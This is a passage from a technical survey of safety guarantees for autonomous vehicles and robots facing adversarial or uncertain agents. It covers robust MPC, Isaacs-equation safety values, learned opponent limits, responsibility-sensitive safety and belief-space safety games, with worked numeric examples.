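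Planners for driving often use the opponent model in the constraints as well. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025) compare five MPC designs for a car merging from a ramp. One is robust MPC, which plans against the worst action in the other car's admissible set and which they describe as often too conservative. The other four plan over a tree of possible futures built from sampled actions of the other driver. Some of these trees include the driver's reactions to the ego car, and the most elaborate designs also estimate whether the driver is cautious or aggressive and choose movements that help reveal which. But the tree designs enforce the safe distance only in the sampled futures. The simulated driver's acceleration includes unbounded Gaussian noise, so no finite tree could cover everything that driver might do. A worst-case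 guarantee would need a separate check against the full admissible set.

### The two-player safety value

A tube can miss states from which a better controller would be safe. To find every safe state, theorists treat safety as a game between the ego and the opponent. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin, which is negative when the state $x$ breaks a limit. For the cart, $g(x) = 1 - |x|$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, define the value of the game by the Isaacs equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

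$$V(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, V\bigl(f(x,u,d)\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

Here $u$ is the ego's input, $d$ is the opponent's action and $f$ gives the next state. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the ego will have if it plays as well as possible and the opponent does its worst. The term $g(x)$ is the margin now, and the other term covers the margin at all later steps.

For the cart with shoves of up to 0.1, the solution is $V(x) = \min(1 - |x|,\ 0.9)$. The ego can always steer back to the centre, but a shove can then move the cart by 0.1, so no controller can guarantee a permanent margin above 0.9. The states where $V$ is at least zero form the maximal robust safe set, which is the largest robust invariant set within the limits. Here it is the whole track. No controller, learned or not, can guarantee safety from a state outside this set.

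### Who moves second

In the Isaacs equation, the ego commits to an input and the opponent then responds to it. Oh and colleagues call this an "informational advantage" for the disturbance. In the cart example, an ego that saw each shove before choosing its input could cancel the shove and hold the cart at the centre, with a permanent margin of 1. Because the ego has to commit first, it can secure a margin of only 0.9.

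The order of moves can also decide who wins. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors and an opponent can block one. If the opponent chooses second, it can always block the door the robot chose, but if it has to choose first, the robot always gets through. A guarantee proved against an opponent that moves second also holds against one that reacts late or knows less, but a guarantee that relies on the ego moving second fails if the opponent is the one reacting. It is therefore safer to assume that the opponent moves second unless the ego will see the opponent's action in time to respond.

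Planning against a prediction puts the ego vehicle in the position of moving second, because the planner takes the other driver's predicted action as fixed and finds the best reply to it. This order is wrong if the other driver reacts to what the ego does. For example, the ego might plan to pull out because it predicts that another driver will hold a steady speed, but the driver speeds up on seeing it pull out.

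*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) requires the opponent's strategy to be non-anticipative, meaning that if two input signals from the ego are identical up to some moment, the opponent's responses to them must also be identical up to that moment. The opponent can therefore use the ego's past and current inputs, but not its future ones. Min-max MPC with a fixed sequence of inputs is harsher on the ego, because the opponent chooses its actions knowing the ego's entire plan, and the ego cannot respond.

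Faster control reduces the value of moving second. If the cart's controller acted ten times as often and the opponent could shove by only 0.01 in each shorter step, the advantage would shrink to 0.01. In continuous time it can disappear altogether. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) assumes what theorists call the Isaacs condition, which for every vector $p$ requires

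$$\max_u \min_d\ p^\top\bigl(f(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d\bigr) = \min_d \max_u\ p^\top\bigl(f(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d\bigr).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the motion without either player's input, and $G$ and $E$ describe how the two inputs act on the system. Equations of this form always satisfy the condition, because the inputs appear in separate terms and neither player's best choice depends on the other's. The condition would fail for the two doors, where the outcome depends on whether the choices match. The condition alone does not prove that the order is irrelevant to the whole game. *Escaping two moving sensing disks* (2026), which analyses an evader trying to get out of range of two pursuers' sensors, finds the same value for both orders but notes that this also depends on the shape of the region where the game ends.

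### Learned solutions of the game

The usual way to solve the Isaacs equation is to compute $V$ on a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$. Oh and colleagues trained one network to estimate the safety value, another to control a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, and a third to push the robot over with a force of up to 50 newtons. Their filter limits how far the estimated safety value may fall in one step. Against the learned attacker, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter, in 38% with a filter that intervened only at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter.

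Oh and colleagues prove that their filter's problem always has a solution inside the maximal robust safe set if the value function is exact. They acknowledge that a neural approximation cannot rely directly on that proof. For the learned version, they prove a local result. If the attacker's policy is the worst among all similar policies, a command that passes the filter's check against it also passes against those similar policies. The result does not cover an opponent with a quite different strategy.

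Their test on a simulated pendulum also shows that a run of successes proves little. They started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's supposed safe set and calculated the most harmful disturbance for each one. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in every run, including one built on a formula that Oh and colleagues describe as invalid for a motor of limited strength.

Testing a controller only against a weak opponent can also make it look much safer than it is. In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play both sides of a pursuit game between two wheeled robots with the same speed and turning limits. They started the evader from 100 states that a grid solution classed as narrowly safe. The weakest learned pursuer caught the learned evader in 1% of runs, but a pursuer that followed the grid solution caught it in 17%. The grid solution was not exact, since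 the grid-based pursuer still caught an evader that followed the same solution in 10% of runs.

### When no safe set exists

Sometimes the exact value is negative everywhere, as it is when the opponent can shove the cart harder than the motor can push back.

A vehicle in open space can have the same problem if its pursuer is faster. Patra, Jha and Hota (2026), in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies*, consider a pursuer that moves at a constant speed $v$ and has a limited turning rate. The evader is slower, with a top speed of $\mu$, but can change direction instantly. The pursuer turns at the rate

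$$\omega = \frac{v\sin\alpha}{\rho} + k\alpha,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to the evader, $\alpha$ is the angle between the pursuer's heading and the direction of the evader, and $k$ is a gain. The first term cancels the effect of the pursuer's own movement on $\alpha$, which leaves

$$\dot\alpha = -k\alpha + d, \qquad |d| \le \frac{\mu}{r_c},$$

where $r_c$ is the distance that counts as a capture. This is the cart's error equation in continuous time, with the evader as the bounded disturbance. The pursuer's aiming error settles into a tube of half-width $\mu/(k r_c)$ whatever the evader does. If $k$ is large enough, the pursuer then aims well enough to close the distance.

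Suppose the pursuer moves at 2 metres per second and the evader at 1, capture means coming within 1 metre, and the pursuer starts 10 metres away, facing the evader. With $k = 2$, the theorem guarantees capture within 12 seconds. The proof requires the pursuer to be able to turn at about 8.3 radians per second, which is more than one full turn per second, but the pursuer does not need to know the evader's heading or current speed. The evader therefore has no robust invariant set, and even a perfect model of the pursuer would not create one.

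*Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (2020) proves that a group of slower pursuers can trap a faster evader if they surround it and start close enough to one another. In one simulation, the pursuers had 90% of the evader's speed.

Ordinary traffic contains similar situations. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. It cannot prevent a neighbour from hitting it, and the only way to avoid the situation is "staying in the parking lot". *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) estimates that if every driver in dense traffic wanted to hit the ego vehicle, there would be a collision every few seconds.

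The forward reachable set of a car is the set of all states it can reach in a given time. A car that can accelerate at 8 metres per second squared in any direction can be up to $4t^2$ metres from its expected position after $t$ seconds. That is 4 metres after one second, about the width of a lane, and 36 metres after three seconds. If physical limits are the only constraint on other cars' behaviour, and a planner has to avoid everywhere they could reach, the whole road is soon blocked.

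### Limiting what the opponent may do

Engineers respond by either assuming a weaker opponent or using a weaker definition of safety. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses passive safety, which only requires the robot to stop before any contact. There are no collisions if every moving object does this, but a careless or malicious agent may still hit the robot while it is standing still. Passive safety is a reasonable aim for a slow robot in a warehouse, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway is still in danger.

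Other methods assume that people obey the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines legal safety as never causing an accident while other road users do anything the rules allow. A planner can use set-based prediction to find what the rules allow. As *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) explains, the planner first computes all the space another car could occupy and then removes the parts that it could reach only by breaking a rule. The planner can also remove legal positions from which the car could no longer avoid a violation, such as one just short of a forbidden lane at high sideways speed. The remaining set still contains all legal behaviour but is smaller, so the autonomous vehicle is more likely to find a safe path.

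A verifier can use set-based predictions to supervise a learned controller. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes driving decisions, and a verifier checks them against these predictions. The system also keeps a fail-safe plan that leads to a state where the car can remain safe forever, much like the backup plan in a predictive safety filter. It predicts the other cars' most likely movements to help it interact with them, but its safety guarantee relies on the full sets and covers all behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules and vehicle models.

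A driver who breaks those rules can still cause a crash. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) points out that planners of this type can guarantee that the ego vehicle will not be at fault in a collision, but not that it will avoid one. This guarantee helps assign liability, but passengers also care about collisions that others cause.

### A worked example: following another car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. It defines safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. If all drivers respond properly, no accidents happen. If an accident does happen, a driver who failed to respond properly is responsible.

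For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case is that the leader brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the leader may brake at up to 8. If the follower holds its speed while reacting, the smallest safe gap is

$$\underbrace{30 \times 0.5}_{\text{reaction}} + \underbrace{\frac{30^2}{2\times 6}}_{\text{follower's braking}} - \underbrace{\frac{30^2}{2\times 8}}_{\text{leader's braking}} = 15 + 75 - 56.25 = 33.75 \text{ metres.}$$

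The full RSS formula also allows for acceleration during the reaction time. If the follower might be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared when the leader brakes, the safe gap rises to about 39 metres.

The proof that the follower never hits the leader resembles the one for recursive feasibility. While the gap is safe, the follower may drive freely. When the gap becomes unsafe, the follower must start braking within its reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures there is always enough room for this response, so braking serves as the fallback policy. As with a safety filter, any learned controller can drive the follower while the gap is safe.

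The result depends heavily on the figure for the leader's brakes:

| Leader's hardest braking (m/s²) | Leader's stopping distance (m) | Safe gap (m) | Gap in seconds at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 56.25 | 33.75 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Instant stop | 0 | 90 | 3.0 |

If the follower keeps a gap of 33.75 metres and the leader brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the follower hits the stationary leader at about 11.6 metres per second, or 42 kilometres per hour. Noticing that the leader has broken the assumption does not help, because the follower is already braking as hard as the plan allows.

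When two cars approach each other in the same lane, the guarantee depends on the opponent braking too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the RSS rules, explains that both drivers then share responsibility for avoiding a collision. If both cars have the follower's reaction time and brakes, each needs 90 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 180 metres. If the other driver never brakes, the ego car can stop within its 90 metres and still be hit.

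### Is the bound a fact or an assumption?

If an opponent could choose to exceed a bound, the bound is an assumption about their behaviour rather than a physical limit. A driver cannot brake harder than the tyres allow, but can cross a solid line, so a bound based on that traffic rule assumes the driver will obey it.

The figure of 8 metres per second squared is an assumption rather than a physical limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the leader may be physically able to brake harder and that their proof fails if it does. The follower cannot inspect the leader's brakes, and a leader that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. Only the assumption of an instant stop covers every case, but it requires a gap of 90 metres, which in their view prevents a normal flow of traffic. They therefore propose that regulators set the values.

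The engineering association IEEE has standardised part of this choice. Its 2022 standard, 2846, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in a set of driving scenarios. The assumptions concern movement, such as speed and acceleration, and cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides from the working group, gives one aim as avoiding unnecessary constraints on the automated vehicle, so the standard is openly a compromise between safety and usefulness. According to IEEE's page for the working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety. A 2024 guide explains how developers can choose and validate the numbers. If they take the numbers from recorded traffic, the bound may exclude things that drivers can do but did not do in the recordings. A bound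 learned from a single driver's recent behaviour has the same weakness and rests on much less data.

Developers can also watch for signs that someone is about to break the rules, as *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) recommends. This helps if the warning comes while the ego still has a plan that is safe against the larger set of actions. In the car example, a follower warned early enough could drop back from 33.75 to 45 metres before the leader brakes.

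### When every agent plans for itself

If the other agents also run controllers, they can replace some of these assumptions with an agreement. *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (Patra, Jain and Hota, 2026) extends tube MPC to several agents that each minimise their own cost. Each agent has linear dynamics and its own bounded disturbance and limits, and the agents share some constraints.

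Two carts exposed to wind, A on the left and B on the right, must stay at least 0.5 apart. With a feedback gain of −1, each cart stays within 0.1 of its plan. Each broadcasts this bound, and they tighten the shared constraint so that their planned positions are at least 0.7 apart. Neither needs to share its dynamics or cost function. They also divide the space at the end of the plan, for example by having A finish at −0.35 or further left and B at 0.35 or further right. Each can then check its own terminal set independently.

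At every step, the agents jointly compute a generalised Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent could lower its own cost by changing only its own plan within the shared constraints. Patra, Jain and Hota prove that if the joint problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step for every allowed disturbance. They prove this by shifting all the agents' plans forward together. They also prove that the agents settle close to a steady equilibrium, each within its own tube. The paper reports no experiments.

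The convergence proof assumes that each agent's cost depends only on its own movements. The agents then compete only for space, and the equilibrium is also the plan that minimises their total cost. A racing driver who wants to finish ahead of a rival has a cost that also depends on the rival's movements, and Patra, Jain and Hota leave such coupled costs as an open problem. The feasibility proof does not use the costs, but it requires every agent to report its tightening figure honestly and follow the joint plan.

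The disturbances in the theorem are the gusts that hit each cart, so its guarantee does not cover B ignoring the agreement. If the carts are 0.7 apart and B suddenly moves 0.5 towards A, the gap falls to 0.2 before A can respond. Without the agreement, A would have to treat every move B can make as a disturbance, and it would have no safe set. B could chase A at full power, and with the wind against A the gap would shrink by up to 0.2 per step even while A fled as fast as its motor allowed.

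## What happens to the guarantee when the opponent's limits are learned from observation?

An ego that has no agreement with an opponent can still observe the opponent's behaviour. Tyre grip may allow a car to brake at 8 metres per second squared, but a cautious driver may never use more than 2. A planner can therefore replace the admissible control set with a learned control set, a smaller set inferred from the driver's past behaviour. The robust MPC proof also holds for this smaller set, but the guarantee then applies only if the driver stays inside it.

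### Fitting a set to a driver's accelerations

*Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that learns this set while driving, without training data. At every time step, the ego vehicle measures the other vehicle's velocity and divides the change since the last step by the step's duration. This gives a growing list of accelerations $u_1, u_2, \dots$, each with a forward and a sideways component.

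The admissible set is a polygon, written as $Hu \le \mathbf 1$, where each row of $H$ describes one side and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The learned set has sides in the same directions, but closer in. It consists of all $u$ with $H(u-y) \le \theta$, where $y$ shifts the set and $\theta$ determines how far out each side lies. A linear program chooses these numbers:

$$\min_{y,\theta,\rho}\ \mathbf 1^\top\theta+\rho$$

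$$\text{subject to } H(u_j-y)\le\theta \text{ for every } j,\quad Hy\le(1-\rho)\mathbf 1,\quad 0\le\theta\le\rho\mathbf 1,\quad \rho\le 1.$$

The first constraint keeps every recorded acceleration inside the learned set, and the others keep the learned set inside the admissible one. The objective makes the learned set small. Suppose a car moves only in a straight line, its admissible set runs from −8 to 8, and its recorded accelerations range from −2 to 1. The solution is $y = -0.5$ and $\theta = 0.1875$ for both sides, which gives a learned set from −2 to 1. In one dimension, the learned set is simply the range of the recorded accelerations.

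The program takes longer as the list grows, from 9 milliseconds with 50 records to 40 with 500 when the admissible set is a square. Zhou and colleagues give two faster versions. One computes the smallest set that contains the previous learned set and the latest acceleration, which takes about 2 milliseconds however long the list is, but this set can only grow. The other uses only the most recent records, such as the last 30, so its set can shrink again when a driver calms down. In a test where a vehicle drove gently for 50 steps and then aggressively, both versions responded one step after the change.

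### From accelerations to a plan

The planner turns the learned set $\hat U$ into forward reachable sets. It starts from the opponent's measured state $x$ and applies a simple model of its motion:

$$R_0 = \{x\}, \qquad R_{i+1} = A R_i \oplus B\hat U.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. At each step of the plan, the ego must keep a minimum distance from every position in the corresponding set. The plan has ten steps of 0.25 seconds, so it covers 2.5 seconds. In that time, a car limited to 2 metres per second squared can end up 6.25 metres ahead of or behind its expected position. A car limited to 8 metres per second squared can end up 25 metres away from it.

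Unlike the robust MPC schemes described earlier, the planner can reduce the minimum distance, even to zero, in return for a large penalty in the cost. It also has no terminal set, so a plan may end in a state from which no safe continuation exists.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in 300 simulated runs with robot cars about 30 centimetres long. The ego vehicle had to reach a target in a closed area while another vehicle, which started from a different state in each run, drove to its own target. They compared three planners that differed only in the set used for prediction. One used the learned set, one used the admissible set, and one assumed the other vehicle would keep a constant velocity.

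| Prediction uses | Runs without collision, horizon 10 (%) | Runs without collision, horizon 8 (%) | Task completed, horizon 10 (%) | Task completed, horizon 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Admissible set | 98.3 | 100 | 65.1 | 80 |
| Constant velocity | 40.3 | 30.7 | 100 | 100 |

The completion rates count only runs without a collision. The most cautious planner crashed only into the edge of the driving area. The region it had to avoid grew with every step of the horizon, which sometimes left too little room in a closed space. With the shorter horizon, the region stayed smaller and the crashes disappeared.

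These crashes do not contradict the robust MPC theorem, because the worst-case planner in the comparison also had a soft distance limit and no terminal set. A planner with a full proof would have found no plan at the start of these runs, so its operator would have known not to begin them.

Using the learned set barely reduced performance. At horizon 10, the average total cost was 2,001, compared with 1,967 for the constant-velocity planner and 4,496 for the worst-case planner. The evidence for safety is weaker. By the formula for tests without a failure, 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. In the closest run, the vehicles passed 5.7 centimetres apart.

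Zhou and colleagues state that their method "in theory, does not guarantee safety in motion planning". When they predicted the motion of a more realistic vehicle, some of its trajectories left the predicted region. They add that the learned set is reliably close to the true one only if the driver's range of actions never changes and each action is independent of the last, conditions they call stringent in practice.

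The method is also most optimistic when it has the least information about the other vehicle's limits. It begins with a small artificial set, and if the other vehicle has only driven at a constant velocity, the method makes the same predictions as the constant-velocity planner, which crashed in about 60% of runs. After a long, uneventful stretch of driving, the ego vehicle's predictions therefore include no braking by the other vehicle.

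### A second trajectory for safety

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) combines a learned set with a proof of recursive feasibility. The autonomous vehicle fits the smallest possible ellipse around another driver's observed accelerations and enlarges it only when a new acceleration falls outside it. Updating the ellipse at every step would take more computation and could make the vehicle's movements jerky.

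The planner computes two trajectories, each covering 50 steps of 0.08 seconds. The nominal trajectory avoids only the positions that other cars will reach if they keep their current velocity. The contingency trajectory avoids the full forward reachable sets for the learned ellipses. In the main simulations, the two must match for the first five steps, so the ego car can follow the faster plan for 0.4 seconds and still switch to the safer one. Geurts and colleagues' framework uses the same idea, but its safety plan relies on a fixed model and fixed margins.

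Let $d_k$ be the ego's distance from the centre of a forbidden ellipse at step $k$, scaled so that the edge is at 1. The contingency trajectory must satisfy

$$d_{k+1} - 1 \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)(d_k - 1).$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the ego only has to stay outside the ellipse. A smaller $\alpha$ also limits how quickly it may approach the edge. The theorems assume that $\alpha$ is 1, but the main simulations used 0.8.

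One theorem covers manoeuvres with a fixed duration, such as changing lanes to reach an exit. If the planner has a solution at the start and no driver leaves the learned set before the end, the planner has a solution at every step and the ego vehicle avoids all collisions. A second theorem covers ordinary driving, where the horizon keeps moving forward. It requires the learned sets to stay unchanged for longer than one horizon (4 seconds in the simulations), and its guarantee ends one horizon before the next update.

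The theorem for ordinary driving also requires each plan to end in a state from which a fallback policy, such as controlled braking, will keep the ego vehicle clear of the other cars. To justify this, Yang and colleagues assume that, beyond the horizon, other drivers will not make "excessively irrational or deliberately adversarial maneuvers". They acknowledge that the guarantees are conditional on the learned sets.

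The ego cannot check the condition on updates while it drives, because whether it holds now depends on what other drivers do in the next 4 seconds. The theorem also does not apply when a driver does something new, which is when the ego most needs a guarantee.

### Why a surprise breaks the shifted plan

To reuse its old plan, the ego needs every region that the new problem forbids to lie inside the region that the old plan already avoided at the same moment. If $R_{i|k}$ is the region predicted at step $k$ for $i$ steps ahead, this means

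$$R_{i|k+1} \subseteq R_{i+1|k}.$$

This holds if the driver's last action was in the learned set and the set has not grown since. An action outside that set breaks both conditions, because it puts the driver in a state the old plan did not allow for and enlarges the set the planner uses for every later step.

Enlarging the learned set usually weakens the guarantee more than the surprising action does. Suppose the learned limit is 2 metres per second squared and the car ahead brakes at 8 for a single step of 0.25 seconds. The old plan assumed that after 2.5 seconds the car would be at most 6.25 metres behind its constant-speed position. The hard step followed by braking at 2 could put it 9.8 metres behind. Because the learned set now includes 8, however, the planner has to allow for braking at 8 throughout, which raises the distance to 25 metres. The old plan may enter the extra 18.75 metres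 that the planner now has to keep clear.

A programmer could avoid this by treating the hard step as an outlier and leaving the learned set unchanged. The planner would then find a solution more often, but a driver who has just begun an emergency stop will probably continue it, and the learned set would not cover that braking.

The shrink-only condition preserves the guarantee when a planner learns its own motor's strength, but it doesn't help with another driver's limits, because a driver who has only been seen driving gently may still brake hard. The learned set therefore has to grow when the driver does something new. This can happen even when the driver isn't trying to deceive anyone, for example when braking to avoid a child in the road.

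Gao, Yan and colleagues, who fit disturbance sets with essentially the same linear program, point out that full recursive feasibility returns once the learned set contains every disturbance that can occur. But the ego vehicle cannot determine when that has happened, because a set that has stopped growing may still be incomplete. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments with real robot cars, the learned set stopped growing after about 4 seconds, when the other vehicle's speed had settled and it was no longer doing anything new.

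Brief encounters make this worse. Suppose a driver brakes hard during one 0.25-second step per hour, at a random time. An ego vehicle that follows this driver for 30 seconds has less than a 1% chance of observing it.

### Predictions that never become stricter

Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, state the requirement in a more general form. Let $g_{n|k}(x,u) \le 0$ be the constraint for time $n$ as predicted at time $k$, such as staying clear of a pedestrian. Their proof of recursive feasibility assumes that, along the planned path,

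$$g_{n|k+1}(x,u) \le g_{n|k}(x,u).$$

If the planner has relied on a position being free at a certain moment, every later prediction for that moment must still show it as free. Batkovic and colleagues prove that predictions meet this requirement when they are forward reachable sets calculated from a fixed bound on the obstacle's actions.

In their simulation of a two-jointed robot arm, the obstacle can depart from its expected path by up to 0.03 at each step, measured in joint angles, so the forbidden circle $i$ steps ahead has a radius of $0.03 + 0.03i$. One step later, the circle for the same moment has shrunk by 0.03 and its centre has moved by at most 0.03, so the new circle lies inside the old one.

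A growing bound would reverse this. If the arm's controller learned that the obstacle could depart by 0.05 per step, the radius for a moment that had been ten steps ahead would rise from 0.33 to 0.48 instead of falling to 0.30, as it should. Yang and colleagues' theorems require a long gap between updates for the same reason. Between updates, the learned set is a fixed bound and the predictions are consistent, but an update can make the predictions stricter. A method that discards old records has this problem each time its set grows back.

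Consistency also requires planning for obstacles the ego vehicle has not yet seen. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van creates a constraint that earlier predictions did not include. Batkovic and colleagues therefore assume that a new obstacle could appear at any moment, either at the edge of the sensors' range or from behind another object, and they require the planned path to stay within the sensors' range.

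Even with a fixed bound, the region that an obstacle could reach keeps growing with time, so each plan must also end in a safe configuration, which for a car could mean being parked in a suitable place. The assumption that this configuration is safe is partly a convention, since a pedestrian can walk into a parked car. Batkovic and colleagues say explicitly that the prediction has to exclude this.

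Requiring every plan to end safely can make a vehicle much slower. In one simulation, a vehicle approaching an obstacle could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, and its 2-second plan had to end at rest. It could not safely go faster than about 2 metres per second, half its target speed. Ordinary MPC went faster but violated the constraint.

### Starting from the worst case

Yang and colleagues remark that their method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial record already includes the worst actions a driver could take. This is correct, but it removes the benefit of learning. Their update, like the growing version by Zhou and colleagues, always keeps the whole previous set. If the first set contains every admissible action, no action can fall outside it, so the set is never updated. The condition on updates then always holds, and the guarantee again covers every admissible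 action, provided the theorem's other assumptions hold. But the planner uses the worst-case set throughout, whatever it observes.

The ego gains from learning only if it starts with a smaller set. Yang and colleagues measured the gain in a simulation based on recorded motorway traffic, in which another car began to change lanes, paused, and then cut in as the ego approached. They ran it 33 times with each planner. They deliberately started the learned set too small, at 0.2 metres per second squared forwards or backwards and 0.1 sideways.

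| Planner | Collisions (%) | Closest distance (m) | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trajectories, learned set | 0 | 1.48 | 19.3 |
| Two trajectories, fixed limit of 3 m/s² | 0 | 6.53 | 15.8 |
| Two trajectories, constant velocity only | 27.3 | 0.31 | 19.9 |
| One trajectory, learned set | 0 | 5.61 | 14.3 |

With two trajectories, learning raised the mean speed by 23% over the fixed limit. The planner with a learned set but only one trajectory was the slowest of all, so learning alone did not produce this gain. That planner also used a different solver, and the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the second trajectory.

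The fixed limit of 3 metres per second squared, which Yang and colleagues label the worst case, is far below what a car can physically do, and they allowed the ego vehicle 5 metres per second squared. None of these planners therefore had a guarantee against an emergency stop. The 33 runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of about 9%.

### Following a car with a learned braking limit

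In the earlier car-following example, both cars travelled at 30 metres per second, and the follower took 0.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 metres per second squared. It needed a gap of 33.75 metres in case the leader braked at 8. Now suppose the leader has never braked harder than 2, and the follower takes this as the leader's limit.

The follower can brake harder than this limit, so it only has to make up for its reaction time. If the leader brakes at 2, the gap shrinks by 0.25 metres while the follower reacts, and the follower is then closing at 1 metre per second. Once it brakes, it loses speed faster than the leader by 4 metres per second every second. The safe gap is

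$$\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.5^2 + \frac{1^2}{2\,(6-2)} = 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 \text{ metres.}$$

The learned limit requires a gap of only about 0.4 metres, which no engineer would allow, so suppose the follower stays 10 metres back, more than 25 times as far. The leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared. By the end of the follower's reaction time, the gap has shrunk by 1 metre and the follower is closing at 4 metres per second. Its brakes are weaker than the leader's, so the closing speed keeps rising even after it brakes. The cars collide about 2.1 seconds after the leader began to brake, at a closing speed of about 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour.

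A higher learned limit does not necessarily make the collision milder. The table shows what happens if the follower keeps exactly the gap its learned limit requires and the leader then brakes at 8.

| Learned limit (m/s²) | Required gap (m) | Time to collision (s) | Closing speed at impact (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
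| 8 | 33.75 | No collision | – |

Over this range, a larger gap that is still too small to prevent a collision makes the impact harder, because the cars have more time to build up a difference in speed.

Faster learning would not prevent the collision when the gap is 10 metres. After a single measurement of the hard brake, the follower can raise its estimate of the leader's braking limit to 8 and calculate that it needs a gap of 33.75 metres, but it is 23.75 metres short. Even a follower that reacted instantly would have needed 18.75 metres when the leader began to brake.

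## Can an adaptive opponent exploit a controller that learns about it?

A driver can exceed a learned limit by accident, but an opponent that knows how the ego vehicle learns can choose to exceed it when the ego is most vulnerable.

Deceiving the ego in this way may leave the opponent no worse off than equilibrium play would. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) analyses a game in which the ego assumes that the opponent will play its equilibrium strategy. The opponent knows this and knows what the ego has observed. At every step it picks the action that is worst for the ego given the ego's mistaken belief. The paper proves that the ego's expected return then never exceeds the value of the game under equilibrium play.

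In other games, the opponent must give something up to deceive. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, study an attacker with a secret destination and a defender who allocates resources according to where the attacker seems to be going. In equilibrium, the attacker chooses randomly between shortest paths and longer ones, which take more time but keep the defender unsure of the destination.

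A designer who expects deception can include the ego's learning process in the safety game, so that the worst case covers what the opponent might lead the ego to believe.

### Putting beliefs into the state

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, known as belief-space safety. In its main example, a self-driving car approaches a person crossing the road and does not know whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. Each possibility is a type $\theta$ with a known set of actions $D_\theta$. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction. A Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second, but only in one direction. The car assigns a probability to each type and updates these probabilities, which form its belief $b$, after every observation.

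When a type's probability falls below a threshold $\epsilon$, such as 0.2, the safety filter stops guarding against it. The learned control set contains the actions of the types that remain:

$$\hat D(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon} D_\theta(x), \qquad z = (x, b).$$

The state of the game is now $z$, which combines the physical state $x$ with the belief $b$. The Isaacs equation becomes

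$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d\,\in\,\hat D(z)} V\bigl(F(z,u,d)\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

As before, $g$ is the safety margin, $u$ is the ego's input and $d$ is the opponent's action. The function $F$ gives both the next physical state and the next belief, so it includes the learning algorithm.

The safety proof assumes that the opponent's action belongs to $\hat D(z)$ at every step, which Hu and colleagues call the Inference Hypothesis. This means the ego must already assign a probability of at least $\epsilon$ to some type that could take that action. If $V(z)$ is at least zero, then the current margin is not negative and some input keeps $V$ at or above zero for every action in $\hat D(z)$. The same argument applies at the next step, so the ego can stay safe forever.

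This removes the need for the shrink-only condition. The filter restores a dropped type as soon as its probability rises above the threshold, and the learned control set grows. In the planners described earlier, such growth could invalidate the old plan. $V$ already accounts for it, because the opponent's possible strategies include causing the filter to restore a dangerous type at the worst moment. $V$ is negative in any state where the ego could not respond in time, so the ego avoids that state in advance.

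The ego car can also act to learn more. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. The car steered left, and to keep threatening it, the person had to move in a way that revealed they were a pedestrian. A pedestrian could not get back fast enough to reach the car, so the car turned right and passed in front.

### How an opponent can manage a belief

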